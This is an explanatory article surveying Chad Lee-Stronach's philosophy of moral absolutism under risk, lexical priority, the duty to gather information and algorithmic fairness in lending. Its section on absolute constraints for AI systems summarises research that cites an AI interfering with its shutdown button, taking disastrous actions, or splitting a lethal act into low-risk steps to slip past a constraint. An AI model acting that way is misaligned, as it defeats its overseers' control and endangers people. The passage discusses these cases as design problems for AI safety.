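# Chad Lee-Stronach on moral absolutes, risk and algorithmic decisions

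## Who is Chad Lee-Stronach, and why is risk a problem for absolute moral rules?

Chad Lee-Stronach is a moral philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how moral and legal rules should guide people who are unsure what their actions will cause. Much of his work defends moral absolutism, the view that morality rules out some acts or trade-offs no matter how much lesser good they would produce. Critics object that absolutist theories give no acceptable guidance when outcomes are uncertain. Lee-Stronach calls this objection the problem of risk, and he answers it with decision theory, the formal study of choice. He has since written on algorithmic decisions and on statistical evidence in court.

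Chad Lee-Stronach came to philosophy through law and economics. *Chad Lee-Stronach Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a law degree and a degree in economics, philosophy and French, both from the University of Wollongong in Australia in 2011, and a master's in analytic philosophy from Barcelona in 2012. In *Chad Lee-Stronach*, a profile by the Australian National University (ANU), he recalls that his earlier studies gave him no chance to explore the ethics of risk in depth. He took up that subject in his doctoral thesis at ANU, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), supervised by Seth Lazar and Alan Hájek. The thesis passed without revisions. One of its external examiners, Sergio Tenenbaum, has argued that duty-based ethics should reject the usual mathematics of risk altogether.

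After a short postdoc at ANU, Lee-Stronach held a fellowship in 2019–20 at Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society and at Apple University, part of Apple Inc. He has been an assistant professor at Northeastern since August 2020. He spent 2023–24 at Harvard as a joint fellow of its ethics centre and its Center for Research on Computation and Society. He was a visiting fellow at ANU in the second half of 2025.

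### Expected value, absolutes and priorities

The central notion of decision theory is expected value, the sum of an option's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it, an outcome worth 90. One of Drugs B and C will cure the patient completely (worth 100) and the other will kill him (worth −100), but the doctor cannot tell which. B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. She ought to give A, even though she knows that either B or C would do better.

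A moral absolutist holds that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. On her view, a judge may not convict a man he knows is innocent to calm a riot, however many people the riot would kill.

Many absolutist theories also involve lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of a lower consideration outweighs a higher one, so the lower only breaks ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A rescue service that ranks lives lexically over property would choose the plan that saves the most people, and would consider property only if two plans saved equally many.

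### The doctor who must never harm

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith put the problem of risk in the form that most later writers discuss. In their case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody can be sure whether he means to kill. Lee-Stronach moves the argument to an emergency ward, where the arithmetic is easier to see. A doctor believes she must never harm a patient. Her patient urgently needs either Drug A or Drug B. One will cure the patient and the other will cause harm, and she does not know which is which.

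If her principle forbids any act with some chance of causing harm, it forbids both drugs and almost everything else she might do. If it forbids only acts that are certain to cause harm, it forbids almost nothing, because harm is rarely certain. The obvious compromise is a probability threshold below which she ignores the possibility of harm when deciding.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and two patients each face an independent 6% risk of harm from treatment. Each treatment on its own is within the limit. But the chance that both patients escape harm is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88.4%, which leaves an 11.6% chance that she harms at least one. So she may treat each patient, but may not treat both. Raising the limit only delays the conflict. With a limit of 50%, it returns at the twelfth patient.

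Thresholds also look arbitrary. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), asks why an outing that is 27% likely to break a promise should be entirely innocent when one that is 28% likely is strictly forbidden. He has an answer for simple cases, such as that of a man who has tickets to a game but half remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise ranks above anything else the man could do, and breaking one ranks below everything. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney argues that nobody could then have a good reason to choose the game. Below 50%, the comparison no longer favours painting at every level, so the threshold follows from the ranking rather than from an arbitrary choice. Tarsney admits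 that his treatment of the two-patient kind of conflict is less satisfying.

### The reply from individual rights

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold. They argue that if the ban on harm rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, then each patient can object only to her own 6% risk. Neither patient faces the combined 11.6% risk, and the pair is not a further person with a right against it, so the doctor may treat both.

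This is a good reply to the case as it stands, but Lee-Stronach shows how much it has to assume. It requires that groups never have rights of their own, since a group right would make the combined risk count again. It also requires that the doctor owe her duty to these particular people. If she owes it to her patients whoever they turn out to be, an 11.6% chance of harming one of them is again over the limit.

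His most telling case involves a single patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug. If every drug carries an independent 6% risk of harming her, each is within the limit, but the whole course of treatment has about a 17% chance of harming her. Here the accumulated risk falls on one person, who can object to it. A defender could answer that the whole course counts as one act. Lee-Stronach thinks this answer is ad hoc without independent support, and he expects the same difficulty wherever risks build up over time. He may be dismissing the answer a little too quickly, since doctors do ask patients to consent to whole courses of treatment. Still, the defender needs a theory of how to count actions, and the appeal to individual rights does not supply one.

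Patrick Hawley, also writing in 2008, proposed a two-step rule: eliminate every option whose chance of violating the prohibition is above the limit, then choose among the rest. Lee-Stronach's counterexample has thirty patients, a limit of 95%, and a 90% chance for each patient that Drug A is the right one. Giving Drug A to all thirty has about a 96% chance of harming at least one of them, so the rule eliminates that option. Giving everyone Drug B is far worse. Mixing the drugs means giving some patients a drug that is probably wrong for them, which would also violate a good doctor's principles. No option is left, although anyone with each patient's interests at heart would give them all Drug A.

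### Forbidden in itself, or forbidden by comparison

Lee-Stronach concludes that these replies change what a theory treats as morally relevant, but the problem lies in the theory's structure. To show this, he uses a framework from Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a moral theory identifies the morally relevant properties of each available act and ranks bundles of those properties. An act is permissible if no alternative's bundle defeats its own.

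Lee-Stronach uses the term Option Absolutism for the view that some acts are forbidden purely for what they are in themselves, whatever the alternatives. Under uncertainty, this means their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Relational Absolutism also takes into account properties that depend on the alternatives, in the way that being the cheapest dish depends on the rest of the menu.

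The thesis contains a short proof that Option Absolutism fails. A hospital might ban Drug C outright because it is too dangerous, even though it sometimes cures. If the only alternative is Drug D, which is certain to kill, Drug C will do at least as well however the facts turn out, and it may save the patient. Any sensible rule would require Drug C, but the ban takes no account of alternatives and still forbids it. If a theory of this kind forbids some merely risky acts and gives a verdict in every case, it therefore violates the principle that one should never choose an option that is sure to be no better than another and might be worse.

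So Jackson and Smith were right about Option Absolutism, but Lee-Stronach claims that hardly anybody holds it. He points out that Kant denied that duties can truly conflict and held that the stronger ground of obligation prevails, which involves comparing grounds. Anscombe condemned the atomic bombing of Nagasaki partly because the Americans had disregarded Japan's wish to negotiate, a reason that also refers to an alternative. On his reading, the libertarian Robert Nozick could accept a rule of maximising one's expected respect for rights.

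A traditional absolutist is most likely to resist here. Jackson and Smith, citing Kant and the Catholic tradition, defined the absolutism they were targeting as a prohibition that holds whatever the alternatives are. Such an absolutist may find it hard to accept that, on Lee-Stronach's version, someone forced to play Russian roulette on an unwilling victim with either five bullets or six is permitted to use five. He replies that "permitted" means very little here. Using five is the least wrongful act available, but it is still wrongful and may call for shame, compensation or punishment. That seems right as advice, but it makes a ranking of considerations absolute instead of a list of forbidden acts, and some self-described absolutists will not recognise the result as their view.

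### What "Morality, Uncertainty" adds

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, which appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, restates the argument and corrects it in one important respect. Its central case is the torture of an innocent child for the sake of society's future happiness, and then a mere risk of the same thing. He sets five conditions that an adequate theory should meet:

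- **Action Guidance:** every act with a moral property is either permissible or impermissible.
- **Impermissible Risk:** some acts are absolutely impermissible even though they are not certain to violate a moral constraint.
- **Permissible Risk:** some acts are permissible even though they might violate one.
- **Moral Equivalence:** morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations are equally permissible.
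- **Moral Dominance:** in a forced choice between two acts that are equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

Option Absolutism has to set a threshold for acceptable risk, whether on the probability of a violation, its expected value or some other statistical measure. If it allows any risks, enough of them together will match a prospect that it forbids. The same conduct is then permissible when described act by act but impermissible when described as a plan, which breaks Moral Equivalence. Option Absolutism also breaks Moral Dominance, for the reason that Drug C illustrates.

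The proof about accumulating risks relies on two assumptions that an opponent could reject. One is Moral Separability, the idea that each moral property adds the same amount to an act's value whatever other properties the act has. The other is that a plan has no moral properties beyond those of its steps. Lee-Stronach says Lazar and Tenenbaum try to avoid the proof's conclusion by denying separability. He classifies Tarsney's threshold as one that shifts with the alternatives, and he regards any such threshold as a disguised form of Relational Absolutism.

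In the article, Lee-Stronach proves that comparing alternatives is not enough to protect a theory's moral constraint, correcting an impression the thesis could leave. Suppose torturing the child counts for minus one million and each person made happy counts for plus one. If values simply add up, making a million and one people happy justifies the torture. With a larger penalty, it would just take more happy people to justify it. So a theory that maximises expected value and accepts Moral Separability has to give up its moral constraint.

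A third type, Property Absolutism, does work. It forbids an act for having certain privileged properties, whatever else may be said for the act. In the torture case, these properties concern respect for the child. Lee-Stronach proves that some theories of this type meet all five conditions and keep the constraint. He gives two examples, one with a strict lexical ranking and one that caps the value of doing good when it competes with doing right. Such theories can still compare options. In the ward with thirty patients, a doctor who minimises expected harm gives everyone Drug A, because it harms three patients on average, while Drug B would harm twenty-seven.

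To show that these are more than formal tricks, he appeals to Moral Inseparability, his term for the idea that the worth of one feature of an act can depend on its other features. Happiness produced by torturing a child counts little or not at all in the torturer's favor, because respecting people is a precondition for the value of helping them. He finds the same idea in Kant, for whom a good will is the condition of every other good, and in Frances Kamm's work on how the moral weight of a consideration changes with its context. This explains the absolutist's refusal without giving a human life infinite value, an assumption that had caused much of the trouble in earlier models. A consequentialist will reject the precondition, but that dispute is about the nature of value rather than risk.

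The five conditions are fairly weak, though. Permissible Risk requires only that some risky act be permissible in some situation. A theory that counted the harm a doctor does but ignored the harm illness does to untreated patients could meet all five conditions and still require her to do nothing whenever that was an option. The thesis raises a similar worry in a footnote about Option Absolutism. Meeting the conditions shows that an absolutist theory can be coherent under risk, but whether its advice is any good depends on what it counts as a wrong.

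### When is there a duty to find out?

In all these cases the doctor acts on the information she has. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) considers whether she should get more information first. The philosopher Holly Smith had argued in 2014 that duty-based theories cannot answer this question properly, at least if they make a person's duties depend on what she believes.

Lee-Stronach sets out the argument in his thesis with another medical case. Drug A will cure a patient if she is receptive to it and worsen her pain if she is not. Drug B only relieves pain. A free and harmless test would show whether she is receptive. Clearly the doctor ought to run it, but Smith doubts that a duty-based theory can explain why. A duty always to gather information would be too crude, since some information is not worth gathering. The duty must therefore derive from the doctor's other duties.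 She should run the test if and only if she believes it would lead her to fulfil those duties better.

Smith then argues that running the test would not improve the doctor's score. Learning the result creates a new duty, such as the duty to give Drug A, but a person earns no moral credit for creating a duty and then fulfilling it. If she did, people would have to make bigger promises than necessary, such as promising to look after their neighbours' children when an offer to feed the goldfish would do. So fulfilling a duty scores 0 and violating one scores −1. A doctor who acts on the beliefs she has at the time scores 0 whether or not she runs the test, so she has no duty to run it.

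Lee-Stronach doubts the premise about credit, because a test may reveal what the doctor's duty already was. But he grants it and attacks the reliance on outright belief. A doctor who neither believes nor disbelieves that the patient is receptive can still have a degree of confidence, perhaps a vague one between 40% and 60%. Without the test, either drug has an expected value of about −0.5. After a test that is 99% accurate, the better drug has an expected value of about −0.01. She ought to run the test because it improves her prospects of treating the patient correctly, even if she has no settled belief that it will. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

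Philip Swenson, in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, had already proposed a different solution for duty-based theories. On his account, an act has more moral value the closer it comes to a moral ideal, and gathering information brings the doctor closer. Lee-Stronach objects that the account ignores degrees of uncertainty, and that closeness to an ideal may not rank acts consistently. He imagines a doctor who refers her patient to a more knowledgeable colleague, then to a kinder one, and finally back to herself, where each referral is an improvement in some respect.

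Tenenbaum raises a deeper objection. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it is far from clear that a 10% chance of lying expresses a tenth of the disrespect, or what multiplying the probability by the amount of disrespect would measure. Lee-Stronach replies that decision theory has many versions, some of which allow incomparable values and strict priorities, and that nobody has proved duty-based ethics incompatible with all of them. This reply mainly shifts the burden of proof to critics rather than settling the question.

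His reply also works less well for the people Smith mainly had in mind, those with no relevant beliefs or false ones. He concedes in a footnote that if the doctor is so ignorant that her confidence could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, new evidence shifts it much less. Mistaken confidence is a problem only when it is extreme. A doctor who is wrongly 95% sure that Drug A will work still gains from the test, which raises her expected value from −0.05 to −0.01. A doctor who is more than 99% sure would give Drug A even after a negative result, so by her own estimate the test has no value.

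## Can a priority that nothing outweighs guide risky choices?

Lee-Stronach's proof that a strict moral ranking can be maintained under risk doesn't settle what numbers someone with such a ranking should use in an expected-value calculation. He had already worked out two answers by the time he published the proof. One changes the arithmetic so that the ranking stays strict, and the other uses ordinary arithmetic but caps the value of lesser goods.

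### An official sets a speed limit

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends lexical priority against the problem of risk. In the thesis chapter of the same name, Lee-Stronach gives the example of a public official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. With a higher limit, passengers would enjoy the ride a little more, but some pedestrians may misjudge the speed of the quiet cars and die. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death.

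Jackson and Smith, and many writers after them, modelled beliefs like hers by giving a death infinite negative value. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. If raising the limit would probably kill many people, and keeping it has a slight chance of killing a few, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the official may choose either. Lee-Stronach points out that the problem is that every option is permitted, because a rule of maximising expected value always permits the best option available. Critics had described the result as paralysis, with every option forbidden.

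He argues that the infinities were never part of the view. Someone who ranks safety above pleasure hasn't said how much more it matters. So he gives each outcome a pair of finite numbers, one for public safety and one for passenger satisfaction. The official compares options on expected safety and considers satisfaction only to break a tie. Suppose there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, whatever she does. Carelessness would reduce safety by 1,000 units under the higher limit and 2 under the current one. Raising the limit then scores (−50, 1) and keeping it scores (−0.1, −1), so she should keep it. The values are arbitrary, but the options no longer tie.

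However, the ranking is now too sensitive to small risks. Suppose a higher limit would make pedestrians much more alert, with only a 0.001 chance of carelessness, while the current limit makes them complacent, with a 0.45 chance. Raising the limit scores (−1, 1) and keeping it scores (−0.9, −1). Because of that 0.001 chance, she must keep the current limit, no matter how many passengers a higher one would please. Martin Smith gives a clearer case in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one-in-ten-million risk of killing somebody. Anyone who ranks lives strictly above headaches would have to stay at home.

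### Which risks may she ignore?

Lee-Stronach's remedy is to set a threshold for odds. The official compares each possibility with the most probable alternative and ignores it if the odds are below that threshold, say 1:99. She therefore ignores the 0.001 chance of carelessness and calculates with the remaining possibilities.

| Situation | Raise the limit | Keep the limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
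| 5% chance of carelessness either way | (−50, 1) | (−0.1, −1) | Keep |
| 0.1% if raised, 45% if kept | (−1, 1) | (−0.9, −1) | Keep |
| The same, ignoring the 0.1% | (0, 1) | (−0.9, −1) | Raise |

Lee-Stronach thinks the right threshold varies by setting. In each setting, it is the one that produces the most expected moral value when people follow it as a rule. An official who investigated every dubious conspiracy theory would make slower and worse decisions about safety. How much she should ignore therefore depends on the stakes, the quality of her information, her skill at weighing it and the time she has.

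This is a decent answer to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, but it rests on human limitations. Lee-Stronach concedes in the next chapter that a more capable decision-maker might handle tiny probabilities well, and so would have no such reason to ignore them. The answer also fits his own example poorly. The official already has the figures −1 and −0.9, so she saves no effort by discarding the possibility, and the outcome she discards is 500 times worse than the one she keeps.

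Thresholds could also produce conflicting verdicts, as they did for the doctor with two patients. Suppose the official should raise the limit only if there is a serious possibility that pedestrians will be careful all week. "Careful on weekdays" and "careful at weekends" may each pass the threshold while "careful all week" fails it. Lee-Stronach replies that "careful on weekdays" is ambiguous, because it includes weeks when people are also careful at the weekend. The official should instead list possibilities that exclude one another: careful all week, on weekdays only, at weekends only, or never. If she applies the threshold once to the whole list, she gets one verdict.

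She could instead list just two options, being careful all week or being careless at some point. Two risks that she would ignore separately may then be too large to ignore together. Lee-Stronach says her moral theory has to settle which list to use. If she is worried that particular people, such as children out at weekends, will bear an unfair share of the danger, she should list the risks separately. If everyone shares the danger equally, as with a nuclear disaster, she may combine them.

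In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) had argued that risk poses a problem for lexical priority in general. On his blog, Fake Nous, he gives a courtroom version of the two-patient conflict. A court may punish people only if they are at least 95% likely to be guilty. Each of two defendants is 96% likely to be guilty, but there is a 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent. Huemer thinks it absurd that punishing both could be unjust as one action but become just if each defendant had a separate jury, making it two actions. Any working justice system is also virtually certain to punish some innocent people, so the whole system would fail to meet the threshold.

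Huemer does not discuss Lee-Stronach's method, but it can easily be applied to his case. A limit of 5% corresponds to odds of 1:19. The odds that only the first defendant is innocent, against both being guilty, are 1:24, so the court ignores that possibility, and likewise for the second defendant. The odds that at least one is innocent are about 1:12, so the court must take that possibility into account. Lee-Stronach avoids a contradiction by fixing the list of possibilities in advance, but the verdict then depends on how the court divides up possibilities, rather than on how it divides up actions. He could say that each defendant has a separate claim not to suffer an unjust punishment, and that this justifies the longer list. That reply is close to the appeal to individual rights that he found inadequate when Aboodi, Borer and Enoch made it.

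### Risk as abnormality

Smith adopts the ranked values and the idea of ignoring small risks, and credits Lee-Stronach with pioneering both. But he shows a deeper dependence on how outcomes are described. Suppose you want to give a friend with a headache one pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisonous and the rest are painkillers, and you ignore risks below one in five million. If you treat the poisonous pills as one outcome, the risk of death is one in a million, which is too large to ignore. If you treat each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each risk falls below the limit. If you also separate the painkillers, an ordinary threshold eliminates every outcome, leaving nothing to calculate with.

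The odds threshold prevents this collapse because it never eliminates the most probable outcome. But its verdicts still aren't stable, since Smith proves, under fairly general assumptions, that dividing the outcomes more finely can change which risks it eliminates. Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't solve the problem. If one poisonous pill would kill one person, another two, another three and so on, you would have to list those outcomes separately, and handing over a pill would become permissible because more lives were at stake.

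Smith also gives a different reason for ignoring small risks. He thinks even an ideal reasoner may ignore them, because treating every drive as a matter of life and death obscures the value of relieving a headache. On his account, people may ignore such risks but need not, and they keep the ignored possibilities in the model in case new evidence makes them likely enough to matter. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and you ignore the last. If you learn that the first will not happen, the probability of the last rises to 1%. If you had deleted it at the start, as Lee-Stronach's method requires, you could not recover it from the model.

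Smith proposes deciding which risks people may ignore by their abnormality, meaning how much explanation an outcome would need if it occurred. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as brake failure. Picking a poisonous pill at random would not, since every pill was equally likely to be picked. Dividing a risk into shorter periods doesn't make it ignorable. Somebody who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward has only a tiny chance of catching the disease in any given second, but infection in that second would need no special explanation. Smith uses abnormality only to decide what to leave out, and weighs everything else by ordinary probability. He proves that past a certain level of detail, describing the outcomes more finely makes no difference.

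Smith's theory gives a strange verdict about the pills. If one pill in a billion is poisonous, the theory still forbids you to offer your friend a pill chosen at random, yet it permits the drive to the pharmacy, which is a hundred times more likely to kill someone. Smith also admits that a highly probable outcome could be abnormal enough to ignore, and leaves that problem for later work. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks add up. In his reply, *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) claims only that a reinterpretation of his theory avoids their criticisms to an extent.

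### The vaccine that turns pink

Other critics object to ignoring any risk, however small. Mitchell Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines a clinician who ignores any risk below one in 500,000 of killing a patient. Her vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of being deadly. Adding a chemical turns it pink and raises that chance a hundredfold, to one in a million. Both risks are below her limit, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

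She could move the threshold somewhere between the two risks. But if a new batch then arrives with a risk of only one in a billion, she must lower the threshold again to prefer it. The ordinary vaccine's risk now counts, so giving it becomes worse than giving none, although it was better before the new batch came. Alternatively, Lee-Stronach could let ignored risks break ties. That would settle Barrington's case, but if the patient slightly preferred pink, there would be no tie, and the clinician would give the patient the more dangerous dose.

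Barrington makes a similar point about severity. A driver who ignores the chance of hitting someone will be indifferent between an ordinary car and one that would launch the world's nuclear weapons if it crashed. Lee-Stronach can reply that higher stakes call for a lower threshold. But if the driver lowers it for the whole decision, she must also count the ordinary car's risk, and under a strict ranking she must then stay at home.

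### A ceiling on the value of headaches

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, instead defend absolute priorities with orthodox expected utility theory. Their central device is bounded value, which Lee-Stronach illustrates in his thesis with a donor who has $1,000, enough to save one life with mosquito nets or to cure ten thousand mild headaches with aspirin. Saving a life is worth 10. Each further headache cured adds less than the one before, so their total value approaches 10 but never reaches it. If the nets are certain to save a life, they are better than any amount of aspirin.

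Suppose that most of the nets are defective, leaving a 1% chance of saving a life. Buying the nets then has an expected value of 0.1, while the aspirin is worth about 5. The donor should buy the aspirin, and she can reach this answer without ignoring anything. Lee-Stronach describes the result as more moderate, since it forbids trading lives for headaches but allows trading chances of saving lives for chances of relieving headaches.

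Putting a ceiling on the total value of curing headaches may be more moderate than an absolutist would like. If saving a life is worth 10 and the ceiling is also 10, a 99% chance of saving a life is worth only 9.9, so curing enough headaches will outweigh it. The priority is strict only when the rescue is certain. With a ceiling of 1, headaches could outweigh only chances below 10%. The ceiling therefore works much like a probability threshold, and somebody still has to decide where to set it. Smith objects that the ceiling also gives unequal weight to people's wellbeing, since curing the ten-thousandth sufferer counts for less than curing the first.

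Lee-Stronach faces a harder problem if the donor, after buying the aspirin, unexpectedly receives another $1,000 and has the same two charities to choose from. If the headaches she has already cured count, a second batch of aspirin adds only about 0.001, and she should buy the nets. If they don't, the aspirin is again worth about 5, and she should buy more of it.

Neither policy works as a general rule. If past cures never count, paying for aspirin in instalments is better than paying at once, because each payment starts again at the bottom of the scale. But nobody thinks paying in instalments makes the same aspirin more valuable. If past cures always count, the value of curing a headache today could depend on every headache anyone has ever cured.

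Lee-Stronach looks for a principled middle way. He considers Lazar's idea that helping the same headache sufferers twice shows disrespect to the person still waiting for a net. But this idea doesn't limit the total value of relieving headaches within a single choice, so he turns to Alex Voorhoeve's principle that sufficiently weak claims do not count against much stronger competing ones. On this view, the value of relieving headaches is bounded only when they compete with something like a life, and the competition can extend over time. If the same person still needs a net, the donor's earlier choice counts and she should now buy the nets, but if a different person needs one, her earlier choice does not count.

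He calls this only a sketch, and the last step is troubling because charities rarely face the same person at risk each time. A donor who met a new malaria sufferer each time would always buy aspirin, and would fail to save about one life for every hundred donations.

Barrington finds a further problem when there are three ranks instead of two. If not killing ranks above saving lives, and saving lives ranks above money, then the value of saving lives also needs a ceiling, so that it can't outweigh a killing. Someone who is about to save five million people whatever he does will be so near that ceiling that one more life is worth less to him than a dollar. The thesis example avoids this problem because it puts no ceiling on the value of lives, but many absolutists want more than two ranks.

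Barrington's alternative is to rule out every option whose expected violation of duty is too great, then choose the best of the rest. This works well in the vaccine case, because the clinician never discards a risk and so will pick the safest dose. As stated, though, the rule can exclude every option, as Hawley's two-step rule did for the doctor with thirty patients.

### Absolute constraints for AI systems

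Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that developers should train advanced AI systems to refuse certain acts, however much value those acts would produce. If a system sets out to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that its makers would approve, so a ban would be a useful safeguard even if nobody knew the system's goals. Constraints could also stop a system from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, trying out disastrous actions in order to learn, or interfering with its own shutdown button. These benefits depend on developers specifying the constraints without loopholes and successfully training systems to follow them.

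His model ranks duties above other values, as Lee-Stronach's official does, but he rounds the expected violation of duty instead of ignoring small probabilities. A tiny risk of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people does not. To train such a system, developers might penalise it for prescribing a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers.

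The paper draws little directly on Lee-Stronach's work. Barrington cites *Moral Priorities under Risk* once, in a long list of theories that discount small probabilities, and presents rounding as an improvement on them. He does not cite *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*. He discusses both models more closely in his 2022 thesis, mainly to criticise them.

Rounding also doesn't solve the problem of accumulating risks. A system could split an action that is certain to kill someone into many steps, each with a risk small enough to round to zero. Barrington acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk. The system would then have to keep track of its past actions, and its developers would have to decide which of those actions still matter, as Lee-Stronach's donor must.

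## When may people rely on an algorithm's prediction?

The doctors, officials and donors in Lee-Stronach's work on risk already have the probabilities they need. Banks, courts and welfare offices increasingly get theirs from software that finds patterns in past data. In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), Lee-Stronach and Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York, argue that relying on such a prediction can be unjust even when it is accurate. As Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar explain in *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022), the article objects to uncritical deference. It allows people to use a prediction, but not to let it settle how they treat someone.

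### Four applicants with the same risk

The argument starts from the Like Cases Maxim, which requires decision-makers to treat similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Philosophers widely accept this as a necessary condition of fair procedure. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim incomplete because it doesn't specify which similarities count.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach propose a more demanding standard, Wide Procedural Justice. Judgments of similarity must take account of structural injustice, the disadvantage that social practices and institutions impose on groups through the positions they create. People who use an algorithm must also scrutinise its outputs, aiming to reduce injustice.

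Their main example is a US mortgage lender whose software predicts which applicants will default. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she had no affordable childcare. B and C are a couple living in a district that was once redlined, which means lenders refused loans there because Black and other marginalised people lived in it. The district still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. D is just as likely to default as the others, but injustice has disadvantaged him less or not at all. The software predicts the risk correctly for all four, and the lender will probably reject them all.

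Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the lender has treated different cases alike, because injustice explains the credit risk that A, B and C present but not D's. If credit risk is the only thing that matters, the cases are the same.

They illustrate this with a causal diagram. One arrow runs from structural injustice to the information on the application form, such as a postcode, and another runs from structural injustice to the risk of default. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Suppose 20% of borrowers in the redlined district default, against 5% elsewhere, and local conditions explain the difference. A model that uses postcodes will predict well for as long as those conditions last, so its accuracy is not evidence that the conditions are fair. If a government fixed them, the two rates would converge and postcodes would stop being informative.

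But the diagram can't show that the lender should treat A differently from D, because everything that predicts default has some cause. D might be a shopkeeper who lost his business in a flood, which wasn't his fault either. The argument needs the further moral claim that disadvantage caused by unjust institutions should matter to a lender in a way that plain bad luck should not.

### Hiding race and gender

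Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach first object that keeping race and gender out of the system, as discrimination law generally encourages, doesn't work, because other information stands in for what the lender has removed. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can stand in for race, since redlined areas tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives another example, from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Software that has no record of applicants' sex may still favour people who majored in mathematics, a subject society steers men towards.

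They also think the goal is objectionable. Neutral treatment has fair effects only if people start from a reasonably fair position, and a lender that assumes they do denies what disadvantaged applicants know from experience. This can be demeaning as well as harmful.

The objection Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider most important is that removing race and gender conceals injustice. If a lender doesn't record race, nobody can tell how much it affects the lender's decisions. This is a good reason to collect the information, but a lender could record race for auditors and still keep it out of the model that scores applicants. So the objection doesn't show that race should affect anyone's score. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do want the law to allow more decisions that take protected features into account. Others had defended using such features to improve predictions, but they would also use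 them to respond to past wrongs.

### What fairness measures leave open

Computer scientists mostly agree that blinding a system is not enough, and they have devised many formal measures of fairness instead. These measures can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

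A lending example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 60% of the people the software flags as high risk would default, and 10% of the rest would.

| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default overall | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged: would default | 360 | 120 |
| Flagged: would repay | 240 | 80 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

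Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, but a reliable borrower in Group X is four times as likely to be flagged. Unless the groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no lender can make the scores mean the same thing in both groups and also equalise the error rates, so someone has to decide which matters more.

The measure closest to the Like Cases Maxim comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who use a mathematical rule called a Lipschitz condition. A lender measures how different two applicants are in ways relevant to the loan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their chances of approval must not differ by more than that amount. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

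Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe the distance between people and the distance between outcomes as equivalent, but the condition sets only an upper limit on the distance between outcomes. A lender that refuses everybody satisfies it. The condition therefore requires treating similar cases similarly but not treating different cases differently, which is the half of the maxim that the mortgage lender breaks. It allows the lender to refuse both A and D, however far apart one places them. It would help A only if somebody first decided that she is close to an applicant whom the lender approves. This supports Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's main point, that the formula depends on a prior human judgment of who is similar to whom.

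That judgment is difficult, they say, partly because people ascribe features such as race to one another, and what an ascription means varies with time and place. Adding a race column to a dataset does not explain how being seen as Black affects someone's chances of getting a loan, and somebody has to decide who belongs in the category.

Disadvantages also interact. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins imagines a society where women are less likely than men to have paid work, and Black people are less likely than women to have it. Black women there might still have jobs more often than white women or Black men, because they are under economic pressure to work and employers consider them suitable for domestic service. Adding the two effects together would instead suggest that Black women are especially unlikely to have jobs. They could still face distinctive injustices when they apply for loans.

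A lender could treat Black women as a separate group and equalise its error rates across all such groups. But if it refuses Ana, who is Black, and Betty, who is white and otherwise in a similar position, the refusal may harm Ana more, because it adds to disadvantages she faces elsewhere. The authors worry that a lender who satisfies a formal measure will believe it has achieved justice, though they don't claim that such measures are useless.

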